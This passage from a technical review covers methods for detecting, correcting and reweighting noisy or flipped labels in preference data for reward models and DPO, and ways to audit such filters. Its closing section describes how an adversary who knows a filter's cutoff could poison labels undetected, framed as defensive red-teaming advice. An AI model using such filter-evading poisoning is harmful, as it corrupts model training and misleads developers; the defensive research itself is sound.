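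The researchers then used part of the held-out data to select the K that brought each policy closest to the clean one. They chose K = 0 for plain trimming in eight of nine runs, and K = 32% for penalised trimming in eight of nine. Neither is close to the true share of 20%, so this procedure can't be used to estimate how many labels are wrong. It also requires a policy trained on clean labels, which a developer who needed the filter wouldn't have.

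The guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of flips. Across all the trimming methods and datasets, only 15 of the 36 values of K that worked best on the selection data met that condition.

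## Correcting or down-weighting labels instead of discarding them

Deleting suspicious comparisons shrinks the dataset, and most filters also delete some good labels. Other methods keep all or most of the data and change how strongly each label affects training. The choice among them depends mainly on what the user already knows, because some methods require the flip rate, others require a sample of trusted labels, and a few require only a tuning constant.

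### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Suppose every label has the same known probability ε of being flipped. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a loss that cancels the effect of such flips on average. If L(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) is the logistic loss at signed margin m, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)·L(m) − ε·L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why it works, let a be the loss under the true label and b the loss under its reverse. The recorded label is true with probability 1 − ε, so the expected corrected loss is

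[(1 − ε)·((1 − ε)a − εb) + ε·((1 − ε)b − εa)] / (1 − 2ε)
= [(1 − ε)² − ε²]·a / (1 − 2ε) = a.

This is the loss on correct labels, so the corrected loss is unbiased.

Since L(−m) = L(m) + m, the formula simplifies to L(m) − c·m, where c = ε/(1 − 2ε). At a 10% flip rate, c is 0.125, and the correction adds 0.125 to the size of the gradient with respect to m for every recorded label, right or wrong. A flipped label at m = −5 therefore has a slightly larger gradient than before. The method only undoes the shrinkage that flips cause across the whole dataset, without trying to find them.

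A wrong guess for ε can do a lot of damage. Take a large group of similar comparisons in which 80% of clean labels favour A. With 10% random flips, 74% of the recorded labels favour A. If q is this recorded share, the corrected loss leads to a fitted probability of (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where ε is now the assumed rate:

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted probability | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 1.05 |
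| 5% | 77% | 1.19 |
| 10% (correct) | 80% | 1.39 |
| 15% | 84% | 1.68 |
| 20% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 26% | 100% | no finite value |

Overestimating the flip rate is worse than underestimating it by the same amount. Once the assumed rate reaches the share of labels that contradict the model, the fit's confidence grows without limit, as it does with too much trimming. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, the correction nearly tripled the relative error when no labels were flipped.

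The formula may also explain why this correction did well against random flips but badly against the targeted attack on 30% of the SHP labels. At an assumed rate of 30%, the fitted margin is finite only if the recorded share is between 30% and 70%. Random flips keep the share in that range, but an attacker who flips only some kinds of comparison does not.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, which requires clean held-out labels. If the held-out labels contain the same flips, the ordinary loss on them is lowest at a fitted probability of 74%, which corresponds to no correction.

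Even when the assumed flip rate is correct, flipped labels make the estimate less precise. For policies with linear scores, the error bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. This factor is 1.25 at 10% flips and 2.5 at 30%.

A known flip rate ε can also go directly into the model, which then gives the recorded label probability (1 − ε)·σ(m) + ε·σ(−m). Luo and colleagues trace this approach to a 1988 paper by Copas. In a group of similar comparisons, it gives the same fitted probability as the corrected loss, but clear-cut flips have much less pull. With ε = 10%, a label at m = −5 has a pull of 0.05, compared with 0.99 under the ordinary loss and 1.12 under the corrected one. The likelihood version therefore works like soft trimming, but its loss isn't convex, so the result can depend on the starting point.

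The flip rate ε is known exactly when developers randomise labels to protect annotators' privacy. For this case, Zhou and colleagues code the labels as +1 and −1 and divide them by 1 − 2ε before fitting with a squared loss. In the example, the recorded labels average 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.6, the average of the clean labels. If someone corrupts labels after the randomisation, the division magnifies those errors too, and the error bounds are worse.

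### A separate shift for each comparison

R3M, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, does not need a flip rate. It adds a shift δ to the signed margin of each comparison and charges a price λ per unit of shift. For each comparison, it minimises

−log σ(m + δ) + λ·|δ|.

The best shift for a label with signed margin m is ln(1/λ − 1) − m if that is positive, and zero otherwise. At λ = 0.9, for example, only labels with a margin below −2.2 get a shift. A label at −5 gets a shift of 2.8, which raises its modelled probability from 0.7% to 10%.

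Such shifts are closely related to trimming, most clearly in the case of ratings. Suppose each rating can have a shift γ, so that its squared residual becomes (r − γ)². If the user allows n − h shifts of any size without penalty, the best choice is to cancel the n − h largest residuals. This leaves the sum of the h smallest squared residuals, which is the LTS objective. If every shift instead adds the same penalty regardless of its size, the result is the capped loss described earlier, which trims every residual beyond a cutoff.

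An absolute-value penalty behaves differently because it grows with the size of the shift. The best shift reduces a large residual only to λ, so the outlier still pulls on the estimate with strength λ, however far away it is. For the numbers 21, 23, 25, 26, 26 and 299, this penalty with λ = 5 gives an estimate of 25.2, while dropping the 299 gives 24.2.

With many outliers on the same side, these pulls add up. In the earlier example, 150 of the 1,000 ratings were about 40 points too high. With λ = 20, the absolute-value penalty leaves the estimate about 3.6 points too high, compared with 6 points for the ordinary mean and almost zero for a fit that trims at 20 points. A larger sample with the same share of bad ratings would give the same bias. Luo and colleagues cite She and Owen's 2011 proof that an absolute-value penalty does not give the consistent estimates that a suitable nonconvex penalty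 can.

For comparisons, the penalty limits each label's influence on the fit to λ, but the ordinary logistic loss already limits it to 1, so λ = 0.9 makes little difference. A lower λ reduces the influence of flipped labels more, but it also distorts the fit when the labels are clean. If 80 of 100 clean labels favour one side, λ = 0.5 raises the fitted probability from 80% to 87.5%.

The theory behind R3M also helps little at realistic error rates. Its bound on the squared error of the rewards contains a term proportional to s/n, where s is the number of corrupted comparisons, so it guarantees a vanishing error only if the corrupted share also vanishes. The theorem also sets λ to 1/n in an objective that averages the loss over n comparisons but does not average the penalty. The penalty on each comparison is then 1 per unit of shift, on the same scale as that comparison's loss. A unit of shift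 always lowers the loss by less than 1, so every shift stays at zero and the theorem, as printed, describes the ordinary fit.

In experiments, R3M outperformed standard training on three simulated robots with three kinds of label error. Its DPO version also beat ordinary DPO on dialogue and summarisation with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

### Weights that reduce or reverse a label

RW-DPO, the weighting method of Luo and colleagues, gives each comparison a reliability weight w between 0 and 1. The recorded label then has probability

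w·σ(m) + (1 − w)·σ(−m).

This is the likelihood for a known flip rate, except that each comparison has its own flip rate, 1 − w. The label counts as it does in DPO when w = 1, has no effect when w = ½, and counts as the opposite label when w = 0.

The method alternates between updating the model and updating the weights. It first divides each signed margin by a robust estimate of the margins' standard deviation to get z, and sets g = |tanh(z/2)|. If z is zero or positive, the new weight is 1. If z is negative, it is

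k(1 + g) / (2g(1 + k)), but at most 1,

where k = λ + ln(w)/a, or zero if that is negative. The constants λ and a come from two settings that the user chooses. One is a cut c, with λ = e^c − 1. Labels with z above −c keep their full weight. The other is a saturation weight, which determines a. Once a comparison's weight falls below it, k is zero and the next update reverses the label, provided the model still contradicts it.

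With c = 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3, λ is 1.72 and a is 0.70. For a label at z = −2.5, g is 0.85 and k starts at 1.72, so the first update gives a weight of 0.69. A lower weight makes k smaller, which lowers the next weight. If the margin stays fixed, the weight then falls to 0.59, 0.54 and 0.49, and reaches zero at the ninth update. A label at z = −1.5 settles at 0.71, and one at z = −0.8 keeps a weight of 1.

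The weight doesn't simply multiply the loss, so moderate weights have a larger effect than you would expect from their size. At a signed margin of −2, a weight of 0.71 reduces a label's pull from 0.88 to 0.13.

In the language-model tests, the researchers used c = 0.85 and a saturation weight of 0.005. With these settings, the method cannot reverse a label, and the most strongly contradicted labels end up with a weight of about 0.54. A label with that weight has less than a tenth of its usual influence, so in practice the method comes close to trimming it.

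Unlike R3M, RW-DPO has a consistency guarantee for a fixed share of flipped labels. The guarantee requires a linear model, margins that grow with the dataset, and a first fit that points in roughly the right direction. It doesn't cover the settings used for the language model.

### When reversing labels makes sense

Reversing labels is an older idea. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Wang and colleagues ranked comparisons by the average margin that several reward models gave them, then reversed the labels of the lowest-ranked fifth. This helped the reward model they trained next, which showed that low-ranked labels can contain useful information, but reversing a fixed fifth is a crude rule.

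If 150 of 1,000 labels are wrong, reversing 200 labels makes at least 50 correct ones wrong. Suppose the 200 include 120 of the wrong labels. Reversing all 200 leaves 110 errors among 1,000 labels (11%), while deleting them leaves 30 errors among 800 (just under 4%). Reversal gives a cleaner dataset than deletion only if the reversed labels are wrong less often than the labels the filter left alone.

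Precision therefore has to be very high before reversal is better than deletion in this respect. It was sometimes above 90% for clear-cut flips in simulations, but at most 50% in the language-model tests. At 50% precision, reversal creates as many errors as it removes.

### A bounded loss without trimming

The squared error on the predicted probability never exceeds 1, so using it as the loss gives some protection against bad labels without having to judge each label. Zhou and colleagues use it in Square χPO, a version of DPO with an extra term that penalizes the policy for moving far from the reference model.

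Their guarantee covers Huber's contamination model, in which an arbitrary bad source supplies a share of the labels, and the user doesn't need to know that share. The guarantee also applies to nonlinear models, whereas those for trimmed likelihood cover only linear scores.

However, a bounded loss doesn't remove the bias within a group of similar comparisons. If 80% of clean labels favour A and 10% of all labels come from a bad source that always picks B, then 72% of the recorded labels favour A. A model flexible enough to fit the group separately will predict 72% under either loss.

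The squared error helps when flips in one part of the data would otherwise distort predictions elsewhere, as in the earlier example with three clear-cut flips.

### Comparing a label with those of similar responses

SelectiveRM is the closest of these methods to trimming. Pan and colleagues designed it for labels on single responses, and it assesses each label partly from the model's predictions for similar responses.

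The cost of matching label i to prediction j is

(squared distance between responses i and j) + (loss between label i and prediction j).

SelectiveRM measures the distance between responses using representations from a frozen language model. It looks for the set of matches between labels and predictions that covers a share κ of the data with the smallest total mismatch. Labels left unmatched don't affect that training step. If the responses were so far apart that each label could match only its own prediction, SelectiveRM would keep the share κ of labels with the lowest losses, which is trimmed likelihood.

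The best κ in the experiments was roughly 1 minus the flip rate, so the method has the same tuning problem as LTS. Memorisation also remains a risk, because a label the network has memorised matches the network's prediction without penalty.

Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets and trained a small network on frozen features. They measured R², the share of variation in the unmodified test labels that the model explains. On HelpSteer, R² was 0.09 for ordinary training and 0.31 for SelectiveRM. A version that had to match every label reached 0.26. A version that could leave labels out but ignored similarity between responses reached 0.28, so leaving labels out helped even without the similarity measure. The researchers warn that the method may fail if an adversary's errors imitate the patterns of clean labels.

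### Estimating error rates from trusted labels

A single flip rate poorly describes errors that depend on the response. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates two rates for every response x: μ(x), the probability that a good response is recorded as bad, and ν(x), the probability that a bad one is recorded as good. Noisy labels alone generally can't determine these rates, so the method also needs a small set of trusted labels.

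A small network predicts μ and ν from the response. The method then converts each recorded label r, which is 0 or 1, into

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, a recorded 1 becomes 1.17 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.5. The converted label then averages 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 for a truly good response and 0 for a truly bad one. Training adjusts the network so that the responses and their converted labels together resemble the trusted set as closely as possible. The reward model then uses a corrected loss like that of Chowdhury and colleagues, but with separate rates for each response.

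The researchers kept 5% of the training data as trusted labels and flipped some of the rest, with probabilities that varied by response. The table gives R² on clean test labels, where a negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Corrected loss with one shared rate | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
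| SelectiveRM | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Letting the rates vary by response helped a lot, especially on HelpSteer. The advantage over SelectiveRM, which used no trusted labels, was much smaller. In these tests, a developer without trusted labels could therefore get most of the benefit by using SelectiveRM.

The reward models also improved the language models trained on them. With Qwen3-8B, the safety score on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, rose from 0.67 under ordinary training to 0.79 with CleanRM.

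Trusted labels are most useful when errors are common. On UltraFeedback, a larger trusted set made almost no difference at a 5% flip rate but a clear difference at 15%. With 20% of labels flipped and only a fifth of the trusted labels (about 1% of the training data), R² was still above 0.47.

CleanRM doesn't yet cover pairwise comparisons. Its experiments also treated the datasets' original labels as trusted, so they don't test labels that experts had checked for a shared bias.

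### Weighting comparisons by their value for a target set

Trusted comparisons can also guide training without any model of how errors arise. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, choose weights that make the trained reward model perform well on a small target set:

1. Start with a weight of 1 for every training comparison, and train the model.
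2. Calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed the final loss on the target set.
3. Raise the weights of comparisons that help, lower those of comparisons that hurt, and repeat.

The calculation in step 2 follows the effect of each weight through many training steps, which takes a lot of computation. Shortcuts that followed the effect through only one step gave worse results.

Weighting 155,577 comparisons from users of the Arena website, with a target set of 6,796 science, mathematics and coding comparisons, reduced the test loss from 0.663 to 0.557. Predicting 50% for every comparison would give a loss of 0.693. But the Arena comparisons cover a much broader range of topics than the target set, so part of the improvement probably comes from favoring relevant comparisons rather than from down-weighting wrong labels.

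Weighting also did better than deletion in a separate test, with a loss of 0.578 compared with 0.619 for the best method that kept only the most valuable comparisons. When the deletion methods kept only a small share of the data, they tended to favour longer responses, which could teach a reward model to rely on length.

The target set can be small. Driss and colleagues compared ways to divide a fixed number of trusted comparisons between ordinary training and the target set. For every total they tried, the best split put 250 in the target set and the rest in ordinary training.

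They also tested data from suspected bots and labels from an AI model. Adding bot data could harm ordinary training, and weighting undid the harm in almost every case. Ordinary training did worse on 45,000 human labels combined with 110,000 from Gemini 3 Flash than on the human labels alone, but weighted training on the combined set did best.

Weighting can help with a shared bias, which a residual-based filter can't detect, as long as the target set doesn't have the same bias. In a simplified linear model, Driss and colleagues prove that choosing the best subset of biased data with a small target set can remove the error completely as the amount of data grows. Training on all the data and then fine-tuning on the target set leaves some error. The proof assumes that the user can find the best subset, which isn't feasible in practice. A low weight also doesn't mean that a label is wrong, because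 a correct label on an irrelevant topic can get one too.

A smaller version computes each weight from the text of the prompt and responses, using only 4,609 parameters. The researchers learned this rule with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and it still improved models of up to 7 billion parameters, including on comparisons that weren't used to learn it.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, try to learn label weights without trusted labels. They reword prompts by translating them into Chinese and back, then look for weights that keep the trained model's preferences stable under the rewording. The method outperformed several versions of DPO when labels were randomly flipped, mostly at medium and high flip rates.

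In their theory, ideal weights would correct the group where 74% of recorded labels favour A instead of 80% by giving labels for A 1.4 times the weight of labels for B. But the proof assumes that clean preference data guides the weighting. Stability is a weaker guide, because a model that always prefers the longer response is perfectly stable when the prompt changes.

### Matching the method to the errors

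| Method | Errors it suits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected loss | Random flips at one rate | An accurate flip rate |
| R3M | A very small share of flips | A penalty λ |
| RW-DPO | Clear-cut flips | A cut, a saturation weight and a first fit in roughly the right direction |
| Reversing the lowest-ranked labels | Flips that a filter can identify with very high precision | A reliable ranking and the number of labels to reverse |
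| Square χPO | A limited share of arbitrary bad labels, especially clear-cut flips | No flip rate or trusted labels |
| SelectiveRM | Errors in single-response labels that conflict with similar responses | The share of labels to keep |
| CleanRM | Errors in single-response labels whose rate varies by response | Trusted labels for about 1% to 5% of the data |
| Weighting by value for a target set | Shared bias, bot data and unreliable sources | A few hundred or more trusted comparisons without the same bias |
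| Weighting by stability under rewording | Random flips | Reworded prompts |

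## Checking a filtered dataset before training on it

A developer can test the filter before deleting the comparisons it flags, even without knowing which labels are wrong. The tests use labels the developer has deliberately flipped, repeated fits, several hundred new human judgments and, finally, a trained model.

### Plant known flips

Planting flips means reversing some labels, keeping a list of them, and running the whole filter again, including the choice of trimming level. The detection rate is the share of planted flips that the filter flags, and the swamping rate is the share of untouched labels that it flags. Luo and colleagues complain that researchers routinely leave out the swamping rate, although it determines whether a method is usable.

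Random flips alone are too easy a test. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, used 19 classification datasets with labels from crude rules, such as counting any film review that contains the word "pleasant" as positive. They consider such errors more realistic than random flips because they depend on the content. For preference data, it makes sense to plant four kinds of flip in separate runs:

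- Random flips.
- Clear-cut flips, on pairs where the annotator called one response much better.
- Flips on close calls, where the annotator said "slightly better" or several annotators split. Choosing them by the filter's own margins would be circular.
- Flips tied to one feature, such as length. Luo and colleagues made the chance of a flip proportional to e^(2z), where z is the feature's value in standard deviations, so one extra standard deviation made a flip 7.4 times as likely. A harsher version flips only labels that favoured the shorter response, which pulls the fit towards length.

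Results on close calls will be poor for any filter, because a single label reveals so little about them.

In a dataset of 20,000 comparisons, planting 200 flips changes the share of bad labels by at most one percentage point. Five runs with different flips give 1,000 planted flips in total, enough to measure a detection rate of 30% to within about 3 points. The one-sided length flips also need a run at a higher share, perhaps 10%, because a few of them can't distort the fit.

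The precision in a planted test means little, because it depends on how many flips the developer planted. With 30% detection and 12% swamping, precision would be 2.5% if flips made up 1% of the labels and 22% if they made up 10%.

The original errors also affect the results. If a share e of the original labels is wrong, some planted flips turn wrong labels into right ones, and some "clean" labels deserve their flags. For random flips, with true detection rate D and true swamping rate S, the test measures

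(1 − e)·D + e·S for detection, and (1 − e)·S + e·D for swamping.

If e is 15%, measured rates of 30% and 12% imply true rates of 34% and 8%. This assumes the original errors are as easy to detect as the planted ones.

### What the rates mean for 20,000 comparisons

Suppose 2,000 of 20,000 comparisons have flipped labels. The table compares two pairs of rates. The first pair is close to what Luo and colleagues measured on a language model, and the second comes from their simulation of trimming on clear-cut flips.

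| | 30% detection, 12% swamping | 94% detection, 0.4% swamping |
|---|---|---|
| Flips discarded | 600 | 1,880 |
| Clean labels discarded | 2,160 | 72 |
| Total discarded | 2,760 | 1,952 |
| Precision | 22% | 96% |
| Flips left | 1,400 of 17,240 | 120 of 18,048 |
| Flip rate afterwards | 8.1% | 0.7% |

With the weaker rates, the filter removes 14% of the data but lowers the flip rate only from 10% to 8.1%. Reducing swamping from 12% to 4% would keep 1,440 more clean comparisons but lower the final flip rate only to 7.5%. Doubling detection to 60% instead would lower it to 4.8%. The final flip rate therefore depends mostly on detection.

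### Refit over a range of h

Each formal method for choosing h yields one value, but a developer also needs to know whether nearby values give the same result. A reasonable range to compare is 2% to 15% trimming, stopping well before the kept labels become separated.

The angle between the coefficient vectors at neighbouring values of h is worth tracking. Their length is less useful because trimming inflates it. If the features are rotationally symmetric, an angle of 9 degrees means that the two models rank 9/180, or 5%, of pairs differently.

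Another check is the overlap between the sets discarded at different trimming levels. The filter discards 2,000 comparisons at 10% trimming and 3,000 at 15%. If the fit is stable, nearly all of the 2,000 should be among the 3,000. Two sets of these sizes drawn at random would share about 300. Repeating each fit with new random starts or on random halves of the data shows how much of the difference between the discarded sets comes from changing h.

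An abrupt change in the fit as h varies suggests that two different models fit the data about equally well, as with the star data. A stable fit is weaker evidence, because if all the annotators favour long answers, the fit can learn that bias at every h.

### Relabel samples of both groups

Deliberately flipping some labels tests how well the filter finds artificial errors. To test how well it finds real ones, people have to judge random samples of the discarded and the kept comparisons, without seeing the recorded labels or knowing which group a comparison came from.

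Suppose reviewers find 43 wrong labels among 200 discarded comparisons and 32 among 400 kept ones. The filter's estimated precision is 21.5%, and the estimated error rate in the kept data is 8%, with a 95% interval from about 5.3% to 10.7%. Applying these rates to all 2,760 discarded and 17,240 kept comparisons gives about 593 and 1,379 wrong labels, so the filter caught an estimated 30% of the errors. The interval for the kept data still includes the original error rate of 10%. Narrowing it to 2 points either way takes about 700 reviews of kept comparisons. A very clean dataset is easier to confirm, since finding no errors in 400 comparisons puts the upper 95% limit on the error rate at about 0.75%.

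Reviewers are likely to check the running total and stop when the result looks good, which makes an ordinary confidence interval unreliable. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid whenever the reviewers stop. Each candidate error rate has two bets against it, one that the true rate is higher and one that it is lower. Each bet starts with 1 unit of money. If the candidate is correct, the expected amount stays at 1, so each bet has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. A 95% sequence rules out a candidate when either bet reaches 40.

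One method for estimating a dataset's error rate concentrates expert reviews on large groups of records with uncertain labels, then reweights the results to keep the estimate unbiased. On 33,403 species labels from Kenya, it needed a median of 603 reviews to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points, while an earlier confidence sequence needed 4,021. How much this helps depends on how strongly errors cluster. If 3,000 of the 17,240 comparisons kept by the filter had 25% wrong labels and the rest had just under 5%, the method would reduce the number of reviews by only about 18%.

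Reviewers also make mistakes. If they call a share f of correct labels wrong and a share g of wrong labels correct, and they report a share q as wrong, the true share is

(q − f) / (1 − f − g).

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image benchmarks, uses this correction. Its single annotator missed 29% of the wrong labels in a small control set, which had only 14 of them. Correcting for these misses raised the estimated share of wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard from 36% to 44%.

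The correction matters even more when few errors remain. If f is 5% and g is 20%, reviewers would report 5.5% wrong labels in a dataset that actually has 0.7%. A mistake of 1 percentage point in f then shifts the corrected estimate by about 1.3 percentage points.

Measuring f and g requires control pairs with a definite answer. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a user asks to move an appointment to 10 AM and one response moves it to 2 PM. Reviewers will make more mistakes on close calls than on pairs like this. Even without mistakes, two Bradley–Terry labels for the same comparison disagree 39% of the time at a margin of 1, so one new label that contradicts the recorded one doesn't prove an error.

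It is better to have several people judge each pair and to let them answer "unclear". *Hard or Mislabeled?* counts unclear answers first as correct and then as wrong. If 24 of 400 kept labels were wrong and 56 were unclear, the error rate would be between 6% and 20%.

Asking a model for these judgments would be cheaper, but a model can make the same errors as the labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reviewed all 400,000 labels in a document-classification benchmark and found about 10.5% of them wrong, yet the best published model matched 98.8% of the test labels. If the test labels have about the same error rate as the rest, the model matched at least 88% of the wrong ones, and a filter based on its residuals would have missed them. The error rate also varied from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, so one topic in a preference dataset could have much worse labels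 than the dataset's average suggests.

Checking samples of discarded comparisons at different levels of fit can show where to stop deleting. For their label-reversal method, Wang and colleagues ranked comparisons by average margin under several reward models, then checked the recorded labels against GPT-4's judgments. GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the labels on the 500 comparisons with the lowest margins, 54.4% in a group with margins near zero, and 95.6% on the 500 with the highest. The worst-fitting labels may therefore be mostly wrong even when a filter's overall precision is low, although GPT-4 and the reward models could have shared some preferences that the annotators didn't have.

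### Look for lost minority preferences

Suppose a minority group supplies 2,000 of the 20,000 comparisons and sincerely disagrees with the majority on 30% of them, by clear margins. A filter that catches 94% of clear contradictions would discard about 564 of those 600 labels. Only about 36 of the group's remaining 1,436 labels, or 2.5%, would still differ from the majority's preference. The same filter would do very well in a test that deliberately flips labels on clear-cut comparisons and measures how many it catches.

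Disagreement on this scale is plausible. *Diverging Preferences* examined HelpSteer2, where three to five people judged each pair, and found that annotators favoured different responses in 24% of pairs, excluding cases with only ties and slight preferences.

Some researchers deliberately keep the labels that a filter would discard. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used a general reward model to score comparisons from seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. The model's scores contradicted between 36% and 48% of the test labels, depending on the country. The researchers treated the contradicted labels as a sign of distinctive cultural preferences and trained country-specific models on them, giving less weight to the labels that were most strongly contradicted.

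Some of these labels are probably errors, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge. Training only on the contradicted labels, without weights, gave an average accuracy of 47% on all test labels, which is worse than guessing. Training on all of a country's labels raised accuracy from 58.6% to 62.1% on people who weren't in the training data, so part of the disagreement was predictable. But some of that gain may come from the model learning the style of the conversations rather than the country's preferences. The study left out the US and the UK, so it doesn't show whether the general model contradicts majority groups less often.

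Many contradicted labels may also concern pairs in which both responses are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts, with three people and three responses per prompt. In 79% of cases, a majority accepted at least two of the responses, which suggests that many pairs have no wrong answer. They link this result to different cultural perspectives, but the figure alone doesn't show that, because participants accepted 65% of all responses and independent judgments at that rate would give about 80%.

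A filter can also be biased against a group because it has less data on that group. In a small example by Chibane and colleagues, one class made up 10% of the data, and each class had five wrong labels. The ten labels the detector rated least reliable all belonged to the smaller class. After calibration, which adjusts a model's confidence to match how often it is right, the detector flagged labels in both classes. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), a filter designed for privacy also removed minority examples disproportionately, and the model performed worse on them.

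Counting the discards by annotator, topic and, where the data allow it, demographic group shows whether they are clustered. If 100 annotators each labelled 200 comparisons and the filter discarded 13.8% overall, we would expect about 28 discards per annotator, with a standard deviation of 5. The highest count would be around 40 by chance, so the labels of an annotator with 60 discards should be checked. Shuffling the annotators' names within each topic many times gives a better benchmark, because it allows for some topics being harder than others.

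A high count of discarded labels from one annotator can mean carelessness or an unusual but sincere taste. Repeating comparisons helps separate the two, since a careless annotator will often answer the same comparison differently. Someone who always picks the longer response without reading would still look consistent, so a person should read a sample of the discards.

This check requires individual annotations. HelpSteer2 originally contained only the mean of five annotators' scores, but its developers later added the individual scores. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends doing the same for other datasets.

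If the discards cluster in a group whose answers are consistent, the developer should restore them and decide explicitly how to handle the disagreement. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), which used 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people, found that how the developer handles disagreement and the mix of raters both affect the trained model's behavior. One option, from *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025), is to train several reward models together so that the share of models preferring a response matches the share of annotators who prefer it.

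### Train on filtered, unfiltered and randomly thinned data

The next check is to train the same model on the filtered data, on all the data and on several random subsets of the same size as the filtered data. The random subsets are necessary because a smaller dataset changes the number of training steps and how closely the model fits the labels.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. One is close to trimming by fit. It ranks comparisons as Wang and colleagues did, using eight reward models trained on the dataset, but removes the lowest-ranked ones instead of reversing their labels. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model assigned to Llama 3 8B's responses after DPO on the remaining comparisons.

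| Share removed | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| 10% | 6.14 | 3.99 | 6.00 | 5.66 |
| 20% | 5.93 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| 30% | 6.33 | 3.84 | 5.88 | 6.40 |
| 40% | 6.06 | 3.73 | 5.87 | 6.54 |

The filtered data gave a higher score in only 6 of 16 cases. When GPT-4o compared responses from the two models, the model trained on filtered data won or tied more than half the time in 15 of the 16 cases. But this measure counts ties in favour of that model, so two identical models could get the same result.

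A different filter did better by removing a comparison when most of six public reward models preferred the rejected response. This raised the average score on all four datasets.

These gains don't show that the filter removed wrong labels. Another method kept only the 6,000 most complex prompts, without using the labels, and also raised the score on three of the four datasets. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the comparisons the six models had rejected in HelpSteer2, they found many poor prompts, such as plain greetings and vague questions, and some correct labels. Their main results don't include random subsets of the same size as the filtered data. A subset that drops one random comparison on the same topic for each one the filter discards would also be useful, because its mix of topics would match that of the filtered data.

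The models should be tested on relabelled comparisons, because ordinary held-out labels contain the same errors as the training data. The differences between models may be small, and if two models disagree on 50 of 1,000 test comparisons, one has to be right on at least 33 of the 50 for its lead to be unlikely to be due to chance. Results for each topic and group are also worth reporting, since an overall gain can hide a loss for a minority.

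### An adversary who knows the filter

A filter can pass all these checks and still miss a deliberate attack. The planted flips measure how well it detects errors chosen without regard to the filter. An adversary who knows the cutoff can flip only comparisons that stay just inside it. The filter could catch none of those flips even if it catches 94% of other clear-cut flips.

Relabelling a random sample can also miss a concentrated attack. If the filter kept all 100 flips in the earlier medical example, a random sample of 400 from about 18,000 kept comparisons would include about two of them on average, and these would look like ordinary mistakes. If reviewers checked 30 comparisons from that topic, they would find about 20 wrong labels. Developers should therefore sample each sensitive topic separately and not announce the topics in advance.

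They can also ask a separate team to attack the filter with full knowledge of how it works and a fixed number of flips. The damage the team causes is a lower bound on what a real adversary could do. The people who relabel the samples shouldn't be the ones who supplied the original labels, because an adversary among them could confirm the flips.
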